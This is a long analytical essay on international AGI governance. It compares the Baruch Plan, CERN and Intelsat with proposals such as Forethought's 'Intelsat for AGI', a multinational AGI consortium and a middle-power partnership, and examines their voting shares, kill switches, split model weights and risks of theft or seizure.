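Some campaigners want a similar plan for AI. In July 2024, the Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* called for a new global organisation strong enough to manage AI's risks and opportunities for everyone. The coalition's president, Rufo Guerreschi, says it includes ten international organisations and more than 40 advisers. The coalition is trying to reach about a dozen people who could persuade President Trump to lead an AI treaty with China, and it points out that Trump was born on the day Baruch gave his speech. The campaign is small, and in a later funding appeal it reported having received $70,000 in total.

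Guerreschi, in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure in 1946 to the need for all five veto-holding powers to agree. He suggests starting with an open assembly of states that would write the treaty together. This could stop one government from blocking the negotiations, but it wouldn't make that government obey the result. The Soviet Union built its bomb even after losing the 1946 vote by ten to none.

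MIRI's draft would instead give each member of its executive council a veto. The council, at first only the United States and China, would have to decide unanimously. Each country would have the protection that the Soviet Union wanted in 1946, since the other could not outvote it. But the council would also have to approve inspections of suspected violations, so a country that was cheating might be able to block an inspection of itself, which Baruch had wanted to prevent by abolishing the veto.

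## What do CERN and Intelsat show about building together?

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide satellite network, needed agreement only among mostly friendly countries, whereas the Baruch Plan needed two enemies to agree. Both did what their founders hoped. Many advocates of a joint AGI project take CERN as their model, while Forethought prefers Intelsat.

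### CERN, a laboratory that publishes its results

After the Second World War, many of Europe's best physicists left for the United States, which could afford much bigger machines than any one European country. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi wanted to keep physicists in Europe by building a shared particle accelerator. In 1946 he turned down a professorship in Chicago because the secrecy of American nuclear research put him off.

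In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, Kowarski reprints two documents that helped start CERN. One is a message from the French physicist Louis de Broglie to a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. The other is a resolution that the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed and UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, passed in Florence in 1950. CERN's founding convention took effect in September 1954, nearly five years after de Broglie's message.

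The United States helped CERN but never joined it. In a Substack post, Konrad Seifert suggests that it wanted to tie West Germany to its neighbours and to draw European physicists into work that would not lead to a bomb. He calls his account a "patchwork of inferences", but it is consistent with West Germany's inclusion. Early French and Nordic plans had left the country out, yet it became one of the 12 founders, along with communist Yugoslavia.

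The UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960) sets out CERN's original terms. Countries paid according to their national income, and none had to pay more than 25% of the cost of the basic programme. Each had one vote, and most decisions needed only a simple majority. The seven countries that paid least contributed 19% of the money, yet they could have outvoted the five that paid the rest. The current text, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) as amended in 1971, requires a two-thirds majority for budgets.

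CERN's convention bans work "for military requirements" and requires CERN to publish its results. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government. Member states do not have to share information if they think doing so would harm their security.

Britain and France could safely accept the same voting power as Greece because Greece could not use CERN's discoveries against them. They would probably have been less willing to share power equally over a technology that might determine who dominates the world.

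CERN also never had a monopoly. An American laboratory at Brookhaven opened a slightly more powerful accelerator in 1960, a few months after CERN's, and the Soviet Union opened a much more powerful one in 1967. This didn't harm physicists, because a second machine can check the first one's results. But the bargain is supposed to prevent a second AGI project.

### Intelsat, a monopoly led by one country

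In 1962, the US Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The United States had the technology and money to build the system alone. Comsat raised $200 million from investors, the expected cost of the whole system, and ordered the first satellite before any other country had signed up.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States wanted partners anyway. It was losing the space race and hoped to win over developing countries by connecting them. The telephone company AT&T planned its own satellite network, but this would mainly have served rich countries. The United States also needed foreign governments to allow ground stations and set aside radio frequencies. European governments thought about threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and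 joined to get access to it and some say in how Intelsat worked.

To save time, the United States negotiated with a small group. It left out the UN and developing countries, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. According to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010), 15 countries signed the agreement on 20 August 1964, and it bound 11 of them immediately.

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 19 prospective members. Each would own a part of the satellites equal to its share of the cost, and would have the same share of the votes. The shares reflected how much each country was likely to use the system, judging by its international telephone traffic. Here is how some countries' positions compared with their positions at CERN:

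| Country | Share of CERN's costs, 1955–56 | Share of CERN's votes | Share of Intelsat's costs and votes, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not a member | None | 61.0% |
| Britain | 23.84% | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| France | 23.84% | 8.3% | 6.1% |
| West Germany | 17.70% | 8.3% | 6.1% |
| Italy | 10.20% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Switzerland | 3.71% | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| Norway | 1.79% | 8.3% | 0.4% |

The United States could win an ordinary Intelsat vote by itself. For 14 kinds of important decision, such as budgets and large contracts, it also needed partners with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could meet without Europe. Britain, with 8.4%, could not quite meet it alone.

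These rules gave the allies some influence but never enough to overrule the United States. The American share would shrink as more countries joined, but it would stay above half because the agreement capped the newcomers' combined share at 17%. Comsat also managed the system day to day. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, except those related to rockets, which can also carry nuclear warheads. The United States could share satellites and withhold rockets because they are separate machines. This separation would be much harder in an AGI project, because the same model might design both medicines and weapons.

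### The promise to renegotiate

The allies accepted an American majority partly because it was temporary. The 1964 agreement required members to negotiate permanent terms, which were meant to take effect by the start of 1970. At the first conference, in February 1969, Canada's delegate asked for an organisation that was "genuinely international in scope and character", according to *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969).

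The allies got most of what they wanted. The permanent terms capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. They also removed Comsat as manager, with a transition lasting until 1979, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. But the permanent terms took effect in February 1973, three years late. The old terms applied until then, so a country that liked them had good reason to negotiate slowly.

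This is encouraging for a shared-benefit proposal, because a dominant country promised to give up some of its power and then did so. But everyone had expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would strengthen the allies' position. The leader of an AGI project might instead expect its lead to grow. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may then be less willing to promise to give up future influence. It might also be less willing to keep such a promise. A three-year delay would matter far more if the project already had AGI.

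Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 set up a rival, Intersputnik, which remained small. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. It then faced competition from regional satellites in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001.

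The monopoly depended on rockets as well as on the treaty, because European countries that wanted a rival system needed someone to launch it. In the 1970s, the United States agreed to launch France and West Germany's Symphonie satellites only if the two countries did not use them commercially. This helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. An AGI monopoly could depend on advanced chips in a similar way, and countries that could not get them would have a similar reason to make their own.

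Forethought's plan for an AGI project, which also calls for a monopoly, draws heavily on Intelsat.

### Three projects called "CERN for AI"

People use "CERN for AI" to mean a European competitor to the leading AI companies, an international centre for safety research, or a single place where the world would build AGI. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" can therefore disagree about whether it should build AGI.

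The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants a European competitor to the leading AI companies. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues presented it as Europe's "seat at the table" in *CERN for AI* (2024). In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki estimated that it would need about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips to compete by 2026. Members would receive dividends from the models it sold.

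The think tank's later, more detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada. These members would have ultimate control. One independent board of experts would advise them on whether the project was keeping to its mission, and another on whether to scale up and release its models. Other countries could join later with less access to sensitive technology.

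Petropoulos and colleagues call it defeatist to think that Europe is too late to catch up in AI. They point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a very good model with relatively little money, and argue that new training methods give latecomers a chance. They also argue that a public laboratory could concentrate on making AI trustworthy.

Even if they are right, the project would add a competitor to the race. Nobody would be asked to hold back, and the dividends would go to the project's members. A successful European laboratory might still help with a later bargain, because Europe would have something to give up in return for a share of the benefits.

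An essay from the British think tank Chatham House considers the safety research centre. The centre could develop tests and auditing tools that private companies have little reason to pay for, and it could give researchers in poorer countries access to powerful computers. Supporters include the computer scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks it could achieve more than any one company or country.

The main difficulty is that companies would still own the most capable models. Researchers at the centre would depend on those companies for access, and might learn about a danger only after a company had released the model. They might also do better work inside the companies, where they could watch new systems being trained. Chatham House adds that companies could object to handing over copies of their models, since each extra copy creates another opportunity for theft. A centre like this could make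 everyone's AI safer, but it wouldn't determine who builds AGI or who gets the gains.

### Building AGI in one place

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an international project to build AGI itself. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support pausing the development of bigger models if every other company agreed to do the same. He answered, "I think so." He said he had always hoped that as AGI came close, the world's best scientists would work together and "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way". Philosophers, economists and social scientists would help work out what people want from the technology.

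He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes these remarks from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Wright observes that the offer is easy to make because nobody expects all the other companies to accept it soon. Google DeepMind has continued to develop frontier models.

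Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, published a more detailed version in 2024. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes a civilian project that would start with a few companies and countries and gradually grow. It would do four things, with some overlap:

1. Build chips and data centres secure enough to stop even the most capable states from stealing its models.
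2. Research AI safety, and agree on a plan for keeping AI aligned as it becomes much more intelligent than people.
3. Build that AI.
4. Distribute smaller versions of it around the world.

Security comes first because a reckless group could steal whatever the project built. Brundage thinks merging would help with safety too, because the best safety researcher and the best security engineer may now work for different companies, neither of which has the most advanced AI. Like Aschenbrenner, he wants a lead big enough to allow pauses, with small rivals too far behind to win even if they ignored safety completely.

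This is close to the bargain, and Brundage, like Bostrom, argues that the benefits should be shared because everyone bears the risk. But CERN publishes its results, whereas Brundage suggests trying to keep some discoveries from most of the project's own staff, so that a defector could not take enough knowledge to start a rival. He also wants the project to be open about its safety and about who controls its AI, because excessive secrecy would make other countries race harder.

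Brundage isn't certain this is the right plan, and says the biggest obstacle is that nobody has worked out the details. One problem he raises is that good security would require close government involvement, perhaps with America's National Security Agency testing the defences. Other countries might then suspect, perhaps correctly, that American spies had taken over the project.

### What the European Union has set up

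In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen claimed to have "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They argue that CERN succeeded because it had a binding treaty, stable public funding, independence from companies and the Commission, and a single site where scientists could work together. In their view, the Commission has created nothing similar.

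By December 2026, the EU and its members had three main programmes:

- **AI gigafactories.** These are large data centres for training AI. In July the EU invited bids for seven of them, as Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported. It hopes to raise more than €10 billion in public money and another €20 billion from investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. But only about €1 billion was committed at the time, and the chips will be American, as Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, pointed out.
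- **RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe.** Its website opened in October to help scientists find data, computing power and expertise, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind are among the companies that have promised resources, as The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported.
- **The European Future AI Lab.** European countries have agreed to create this laboratory with private companies to work on frontier models. It has over €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

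The laboratory comes closest to what the Centre for Future Generations wanted, although its initial funding is only about 3% of the proposed budget. Two European research associations had asked for far more, €100 billion over six years, according to Science|Business. The laboratory is meant to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese AI, so it resembles a national champion more than a shared-benefit proposal.

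### Would a joint project end the race?

One objection to the comparison with CERN is that its physics has had little military or commercial value. The main exception is the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented there in 1989. CERN gave the technology away in 1993, before most people knew how valuable it would be. Governments already expect AGI to be enormously valuable, so they would argue about how to divide the benefits before the project had built anything.

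Intelsat is a better answer to this objection, because satellites were both profitable and strategically important. But armed forces ran their own satellite systems. If every member of an AGI project could build a separate frontier model for its military, the project would do little to reduce the danger of a race.

Forethought accepts that AGI would have far more important military uses than satellites did. It suggests limiting full membership to a few close allies, perhaps the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. Other countries could join with less access. Limiting full membership would make it easier to share secrets, but China would be outside the project. Forethought recognises that including China might reduce both racing and the risk of war.

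CERN did not stop anyone else from building an accelerator, and a joint AGI project would not automatically stop anyone else from building AGI. Brundage replies that rivals would fall too far behind to matter if the project had most of the best researchers and chips. That is plausible if the leading companies join. If they don't, the project would be a new competitor with a more complicated management structure than theirs.

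Persuading companies to join would be harder for AI than it was for satellites. Congress created Comsat before AT&T had a commercial satellite network to protect, and the US government controlled the rockets. Private companies own almost all the chips used for AI, and they already have products and investors to protect. There may also be less time. Intelsat's members took two years to reach an agreement after Congress acted, even though the group was small and postponed the hardest questions. If governments started now and moved as quickly, they would sign at the end of 2028, but some forecasters expect AGI before then.

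### Builders or inspectors first?

Some people who worry about AI would rather start with an inspection agency like the IAEA. They argue that safety suffers mainly because nobody enforces limits on AI companies, and that another research centre would not change this. A new European laboratory is politically realistic but would do little for safety. Merging all the leading companies and pausing their separate work might do a lot, but the companies are unlikely to agree. These critics therefore want governments to agree on a few things no developer may do, then appoint inspectors to check compliance.

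This order has worked before. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and tightened the limits as scientists learned more. Inspectors would also have to deal with every large developer, including those that refused to take part in a joint project. Chatham House likewise thinks the IAEA or the bodies that oversee aviation and assess climate science may be better models than CERN.

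Supporters of a joint project can reply that an inspectorate might stop a dangerous training run but would build no AGI whose benefits it could share. Countries that gave up their own programmes would want something in return, as countries did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A proposal from the Future of Life Institute (2024) combines the CERN and Intelsat approaches. Only countries that accepted inspections of how they used computing power could import large numbers of advanced chips. One international facility would do all frontier training and share its models under the inspectors' supervision. The chip restrictions would give countries a reason to join and make it harder for outsiders to compete, much as American control of rockets did for Intelsat.

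Import restrictions would do little to restrain a country that can make its own chips, and they would restrain others only if the chip-making countries enforced them. The United States would also have to stop its own companies from training frontier models outside the shared facility. The facility could not have a monopoly until someone could check that nobody else was training a rival model, but inspectors could start work before it existed. Hassabis's version also depends on such checks, because the minimum standards he wants the whole world to accept would achieve little if nobody could tell who was following them.

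## How would a joint AGI project be run?

Even if inspectors could ensure that only one project was training frontier models, governments would still have to agree on who ran it. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote Forethought's plan for a joint project, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI." It sets out in unusual detail who would run the project and includes a draft treaty in plain English.

MacAskill expects to be wrong about many of the plan's specifics, and gives them so that others can criticise and improve them. He doesn't currently intend to pursue the work further. Since first writing the plan, he has become more hesitant about joint projects, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the alignment problem.

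### Intelsat for AGI

The project would take shape roughly like this:

1. Several democracies outside the United States agree on what they want, then negotiate with the United States as a group.
2. Nine founding members sign a treaty. They are the United States, its four intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four countries that are essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany).
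3. Members stop training frontier models outside the project.
4. The project hires one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its AI. It owns the models they build.
5. Half of the project's computing power goes in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine have access to kill switches for the data centres.
6. If it is technically possible, the founders encrypt the model weights and divide them up, so that nobody can use them unless six of the nine agree.
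7. Countries that stay outside the project but also stop training frontier models receive part of the gains.

Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip industry, because MacAskill hopes that leaving it out will make China more willing to join. Taiwan and China could both buy shares later, as could other countries and companies worth more than $1 trillion.

The draft treaty limits training runs outside the project to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the project could change the limit as AI improved. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the limit in nine or ten months. A member could exceed the limit with the project's approval, but would have to let inspectors check that the new AI could not do much to automate AI research.

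That exception could matter a lot. In a companion essay, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill criticizes plans for joint projects, including his own, for neglecting the idea of speeding up helpful kinds of AI. He would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and encourage others, such as forecasting. Companies might then oppose the project less. He isn't sure that developers can separate these abilities, and a model that is very good at science in general may well be good at AI research too.

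The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Although the plan is meant to make AGI safer, this would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill would gladly accept that if the builder were far enough ahead to stop and start development as it chose. The plan has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's, because the extra speed helps only if the project actually stops.

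### Who would decide what?

Countries would vote in proportion to the shares they owned. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the last 23% would be for sale in stages.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These include which company to hire, what values to give the AI, when to deploy a model, and whether to change the treaty.

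The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else would have only 48% of the votes. Any four founders could also block one. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands would have 7.5% of the votes between them and could still stop the release of a model.

However, the draft treaty leaves out the rule about six founders and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This would make the allies much weaker. Even if all eight voted against the United States, their 15% would not be enough to block it. They would also need more than 18 of the remaining 33 percentage points.

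The allies might be weaker still, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If their shares drop out of the count, everyone else's votes are worth more:

| Who holds the shares | Share of the project | Share of votes if countries buy the 23% | Share of votes if companies buy the 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% | 67.5% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 15% | 19.5% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 10% | 13% |
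| Later buyers | 23% | 23% | 0% |

In the last column the United States has just over two-thirds of the votes, so under the draft treaty it could make every major decision alone. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought the 23%, if unsold shares carried no votes. A technical detail could thus easily remove the main check on the strongest member. This would be easy to fix by putting the six-founder rule into the treaty or by capping the American vote, as Intelsat eventually did.

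Under either version, the list of major decisions covers deploying a model but does not mention starting a much larger training run or using a new model inside the project to design its successor. The United States might therefore be able to begin an intelligence explosion by simple majority. The project's safety policy for scaling up its AI would need two-thirds of the votes, so the allies' influence could depend heavily on how strictly they wrote it.

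The voting shares would be fixed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains that if each country's votes depended on its population, a country with AGI could take over by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Giving every country one vote would avoid this, but about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. However, fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

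This is one reason the arrangement is supposed to be temporary. Permanent terms would have to follow by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came first. But changing the treaty counts as a major decision, so the United States could reject any new terms that reduced its power.

### What would good standing be worth?

A country would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to train a model above the limit without permission, and had not attacked members, for example by hacking them. It would not have to be a democracy or support American foreign policy. A country in good standing would get a fair part of any resources that AI made newly valuable, in addition to the shares, access to AI and pledge on sovereignty described earlier.

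Half of the 10% reserve would be split equally between countries and half according to population. Suppose that 150 countries with a total of 6 billion people qualify. Each country gets 5% ÷ 150, or about 0.03%, from the equal half. India, with 1.45 billion people, gets another 1.21% for its population, for a total of 1.24%. A country of 400,000 people, about the size of Iceland, gets almost nothing for its population, so its total is about 0.03%.

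If the project made a profit of $2 trillion a year and paid it all out, India would receive about $25 billion, or $17 per person. The country of 400,000 would receive about $670 million, or nearly $1,700 per person. The whole reserve would come to $200 billion, close to the $209 billion that the Windfall Clause would raise from the same profit. The United States would receive just over $1 trillion, though it would also have paid for much of the project.

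The punishment might have more effect than the reward. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade with the project's members. This would cost them little at first, but if AI later designed most medicines, machines and software, the ban could amount to a nearly complete embargo. A country deciding whether to start a secret programme would have to weigh this loss against its chance of getting AGI before anyone noticed. The ban would least deter the countries that most want AGI for protection, since they might accept poverty in exchange for safety.

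The project would also decide whether a country is in good standing, despite having a stake in the outcome. This counts as a major decision, so the United States would have a veto, and the draft treaty includes no independent court. India might keep every promise and still worry that members would find a reason to cut it off after a quarrel about something else. A tribunal that the project did not control would make the reward for good standing more believable.

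### Could the United States take over the project?

The United States would gain a lot from joining, because other countries would share the costs, foreign researchers would be more willing to help, and the project would get the best chips first. If that wasn't enough to persuade it, its allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to keep American AI out of their markets. MacAskill admits that such threats look far-fetched today, but thinks they would become more likely if governments believed AGI was close. He adds that the threats might not have to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little by joining.

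At the 2026 G7 summit in France, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for something looser than a joint project, a US-led coalition to protect against AI's risks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Its members could agree on safety rules without building anything together.

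The United States might join, wait until the project had AGI, and then seize the data centres on its soil. MacAskill's main defences against this are the kill switches and the divided weights.

A standard method can divide the key to the weights among nine founders so that any six can recover it. Just as two points determine a straight line, six points determine a certain kind of curve. Each founder holds one point on the curve, and the key is the place where the curve crosses an axis, so any six founders can work out the key but five cannot. The United States would need five allies to unlock the weights. Six allies could also unlock them without the United States, which it might not accept.

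This protects weights in storage better than weights in use. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controls the building may be able to copy it. American engineers could also try to disconnect the kill switches before American soldiers took over.

The switches could also cause an unwanted shutdown. The plan does not specify whether one leader could shut everything down alone. If one could, and each of the nine switches had a 1% chance per year of misuse or failure, the chance of an unwanted shutdown would be about 9% per year. Requiring several leaders to act together would make unwanted shutdowns rarer but would also slow the response to a seizure of control.

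MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse to let other countries hold kill switches. As a fallback, he suggests giving each founder a fraction of the project's chips, which it could destroy if it thought the others were cheating. This might be easier to negotiate, but the American chips would keep running after another founder destroyed its own.

The allies' best protection might be their place in the chip supply chain. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Forethought points out that the United States depends on its allies much more for AI than it did for satellites. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines that nobody can currently replace. But the allies would lose much of this power once the United States had enough chips to build AGI. Forethought also leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive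 strategic advantage.

### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that any country could join and that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It might be based at a single site in a neutral country such as Singapore.

They suggested banning training runs outside the consortium above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. About 1,000 H100 chips could reach that in a month. Member governments would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that did not sign. As researchers learned to build capable models with less computing power, the consortium would lower the limit.

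The consortium would start with models no more capable than the best ones of 2023 and redesign them until researchers could prove they were safe. It would then slowly make them more capable. If researchers could not prove that a model was safe, work would stop until somebody made a breakthrough.

Members would first share scientific discoveries from specialised AI, such as new treatments for cancer. Discoveries are easy to share because telling one more country about them takes almost no effort. The consortium would later move on to general-purpose AI and share the profits fairly among its members, but the proposal has no formula for dividing them.

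It has no voting rules either. In a fuller version, *Taking control* (2023), innovation would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts decided it was safe and beneficial. Leaders and experts disagree about this now, and probably still would in a consortium. Without a voting rule, nobody can tell whether China could overrule the United States, or whether three small countries could block them both.

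Hausenloy and colleagues do not claim their plan is politically feasible. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first stop advanced AI development at home, then turn their national bans into a treaty. Governments have so far asked for much less. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

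### A project without the superpowers

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want countries other than the United States and China to build frontier AI together. The 29 authors come from universities, think tanks and research institutes. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several people from Oxford's AI governance group.

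They think that middle powers, such as Germany or Canada, now have to choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind without it. A country that runs its economy on foreign AI can lose access to it. This risk is real, since the United States halted the release of an Anthropic model shortly before the G7 summit, according to BetaKit.

Sharing the work of training a model makes economic sense. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book, and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries can train one together and each run their own copy.

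The three designs compare like this:

| | Intelsat for AGI | Multinational AGI Consortium | Middle-power partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders led by the United States, with others free to buy in | Any country that signs | Middle powers, without the United States or China |
| Monopoly on frontier AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who controls it | Countries vote by shares, and the United States has 52% | Member countries, with no voting rules yet | Member countries oversee managers who run it |
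| Where it works | Data centres in all the founding countries | One very secure site | A few main sites and shared data centres |
| Who gets the benefits | Shareholders, and outsiders in good standing | All members | Members, according to what they contribute |

The partnership, like the proposed European "CERN for AI", would add a competitor without asking anyone to stop building AGI. Abecassis and colleagues argue that it would encourage responsible development elsewhere, because companies would have to compete with it for scarce researchers. This might improve the behaviour of companies that care what researchers think, but it would not give anyone more time.

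The partnership would have a hard time catching up. In October 2025, the known AI clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States had the computing power of 79,000 H100 chips. American clusters had nearly 14 times as much. Abecassis and colleagues were counting on five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the EU did not invite bids for them until July 2026.

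Like the planners of the European laboratory, Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek as evidence that a latecomer can do well with less money. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure includes people who grew up in France or India and now work in California, and nobody knows how many of them would move back.

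Cost is a major point of disagreement. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, which would mean about $38 billion in 2030 if costs kept growing at the same rate. MacAskill expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A group of rich countries could easily afford to compete at $38 billion, but would probably need the United States at $1 trillion. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their figures are unreliable and cite other forecasts that are much higher.

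Middle powers have begun to work together on AI, but on a much smaller scale than a joint AGI project would require. In April, the Canadian company Cohere announced a partnership with the German start-up Aleph Alpha (Fortune, 2026). In November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined France in setting up an AI defence centre, which is meant to share good practice and anticipate advances in AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

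Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of the AI industry, and should not cut off valuable partnerships to try. The blueprint is somewhat less ambitious than that, since the partnership would concentrate on frontier models and keep buying American chips. Although the United States couldn't betray the partnership from the inside, it could stop selling the chips, so the partnership would not be fully independent.

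Even an unsuccessful partnership might help bring about Intelsat for AGI. MacAskill wants the allies to organise before they approach the United States, and says they could threaten, among other things, to start their own AI programme. He compares such a programme to Airbus, which European countries created partly to prevent an American monopoly on large airliners.

### Would a joint project be slow or easy to rob?

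Rivals might overtake a project slowed by committee decisions. To avoid this, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving other countries a real say in only a few decisions and letting the United States run the project from day to day.

The six-founder rule would probably cause little delay. If each founder independently had a 90% chance of approving a major decision, one that needed all nine to agree would pass only 39% of the time. One that needed the United States and any five others would pass about 90% of the time, almost as often as if the United States decided alone. Delays would be more likely when the allies had serious doubts, and in those cases they should be able to delay a decision.

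The Multinational AGI Consortium would be deliberately slow. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs may be less capable, and that putting all the research in one place could hold back safety work too. They would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific leadership, though this would be harder to secure. The slow pace would do no harm as long as the worldwide ban held, but a secret project might easily overtake the consortium if the ban failed.

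Abecassis and colleagues worry most about speed, because their partnership would have rivals from the first day. They would let appointed managers act quickly under the member states' oversight. They don't say how the members would settle a dispute over money or the location of the main laboratories.

Theft is a danger to all three. The consortium would keep its computers off the internet, divide its researchers into groups that each know only part of the work, and threaten leakers with prison. Hausenloy and colleagues are encouraged by the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak but stayed hidden from the public until the United States bombed Hiroshima. But Soviet spies did learn about it, and a thief who copied a finished AGI would have a working system rather than just the plans for one.

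Intelsat for AGI would have many more buildings and staff to protect. Forethought notes in its comparison of one AGI project with several that a large enough project can offer thieves more ways in than several small ones. The middle-power partnership might train models across several countries with federated learning, in which each data centre keeps its own data and shares only what the model has learned from it. This would keep Germany's medical records from France, for example, but it wouldn't protect the model from theft, because every site would usually have a copy.

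*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a special division to prepare responses to the theft of model weights, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power. It also recommends that a separate team estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing the risks would not be judging their own work. Any of the three projects could adopt these measures.

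### Who would hold power, and who would be left out?

MacAskill expects a coalition of democracies to be less likely to turn into a dictatorship than a single country. He argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a group is less likely to want this than one leader picked at random. If nine leaders each had an independent 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five of them did would be less than 0.1%.

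This is a good argument for a council in which every leader has one vote. It is much weaker when applied to Intelsat for AGI, where one government could make all the ordinary decisions. If that government had a 10% chance of being taken over by a would-be dictator, the other eight could reduce the danger only through major decisions, the kill switches, and the divided weights. MacAskill would also forbid the project from making an AI loyal to any one country or person, though somebody would have to check the AI for secret loyalties.

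The consortium would concentrate power even more, since one site would hold the world's only advanced AI. Open membership would help only if the members could control the people who worked at the site. The middle-power partnership does best on this test because it would add another independent centre of power. Abecassis and colleagues also expect its members' differing interests to make it harder for the partnership to keep AI from the rest of the world.

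The founding countries of Intelsat for AGI have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population, but would own 67% of the project. MacAskill calls this "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any real influence.

Forethought also offers a more controversial defence. Moving from one dictator to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while expanding from several hundred million people to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. Including everyone might even make dictatorship more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

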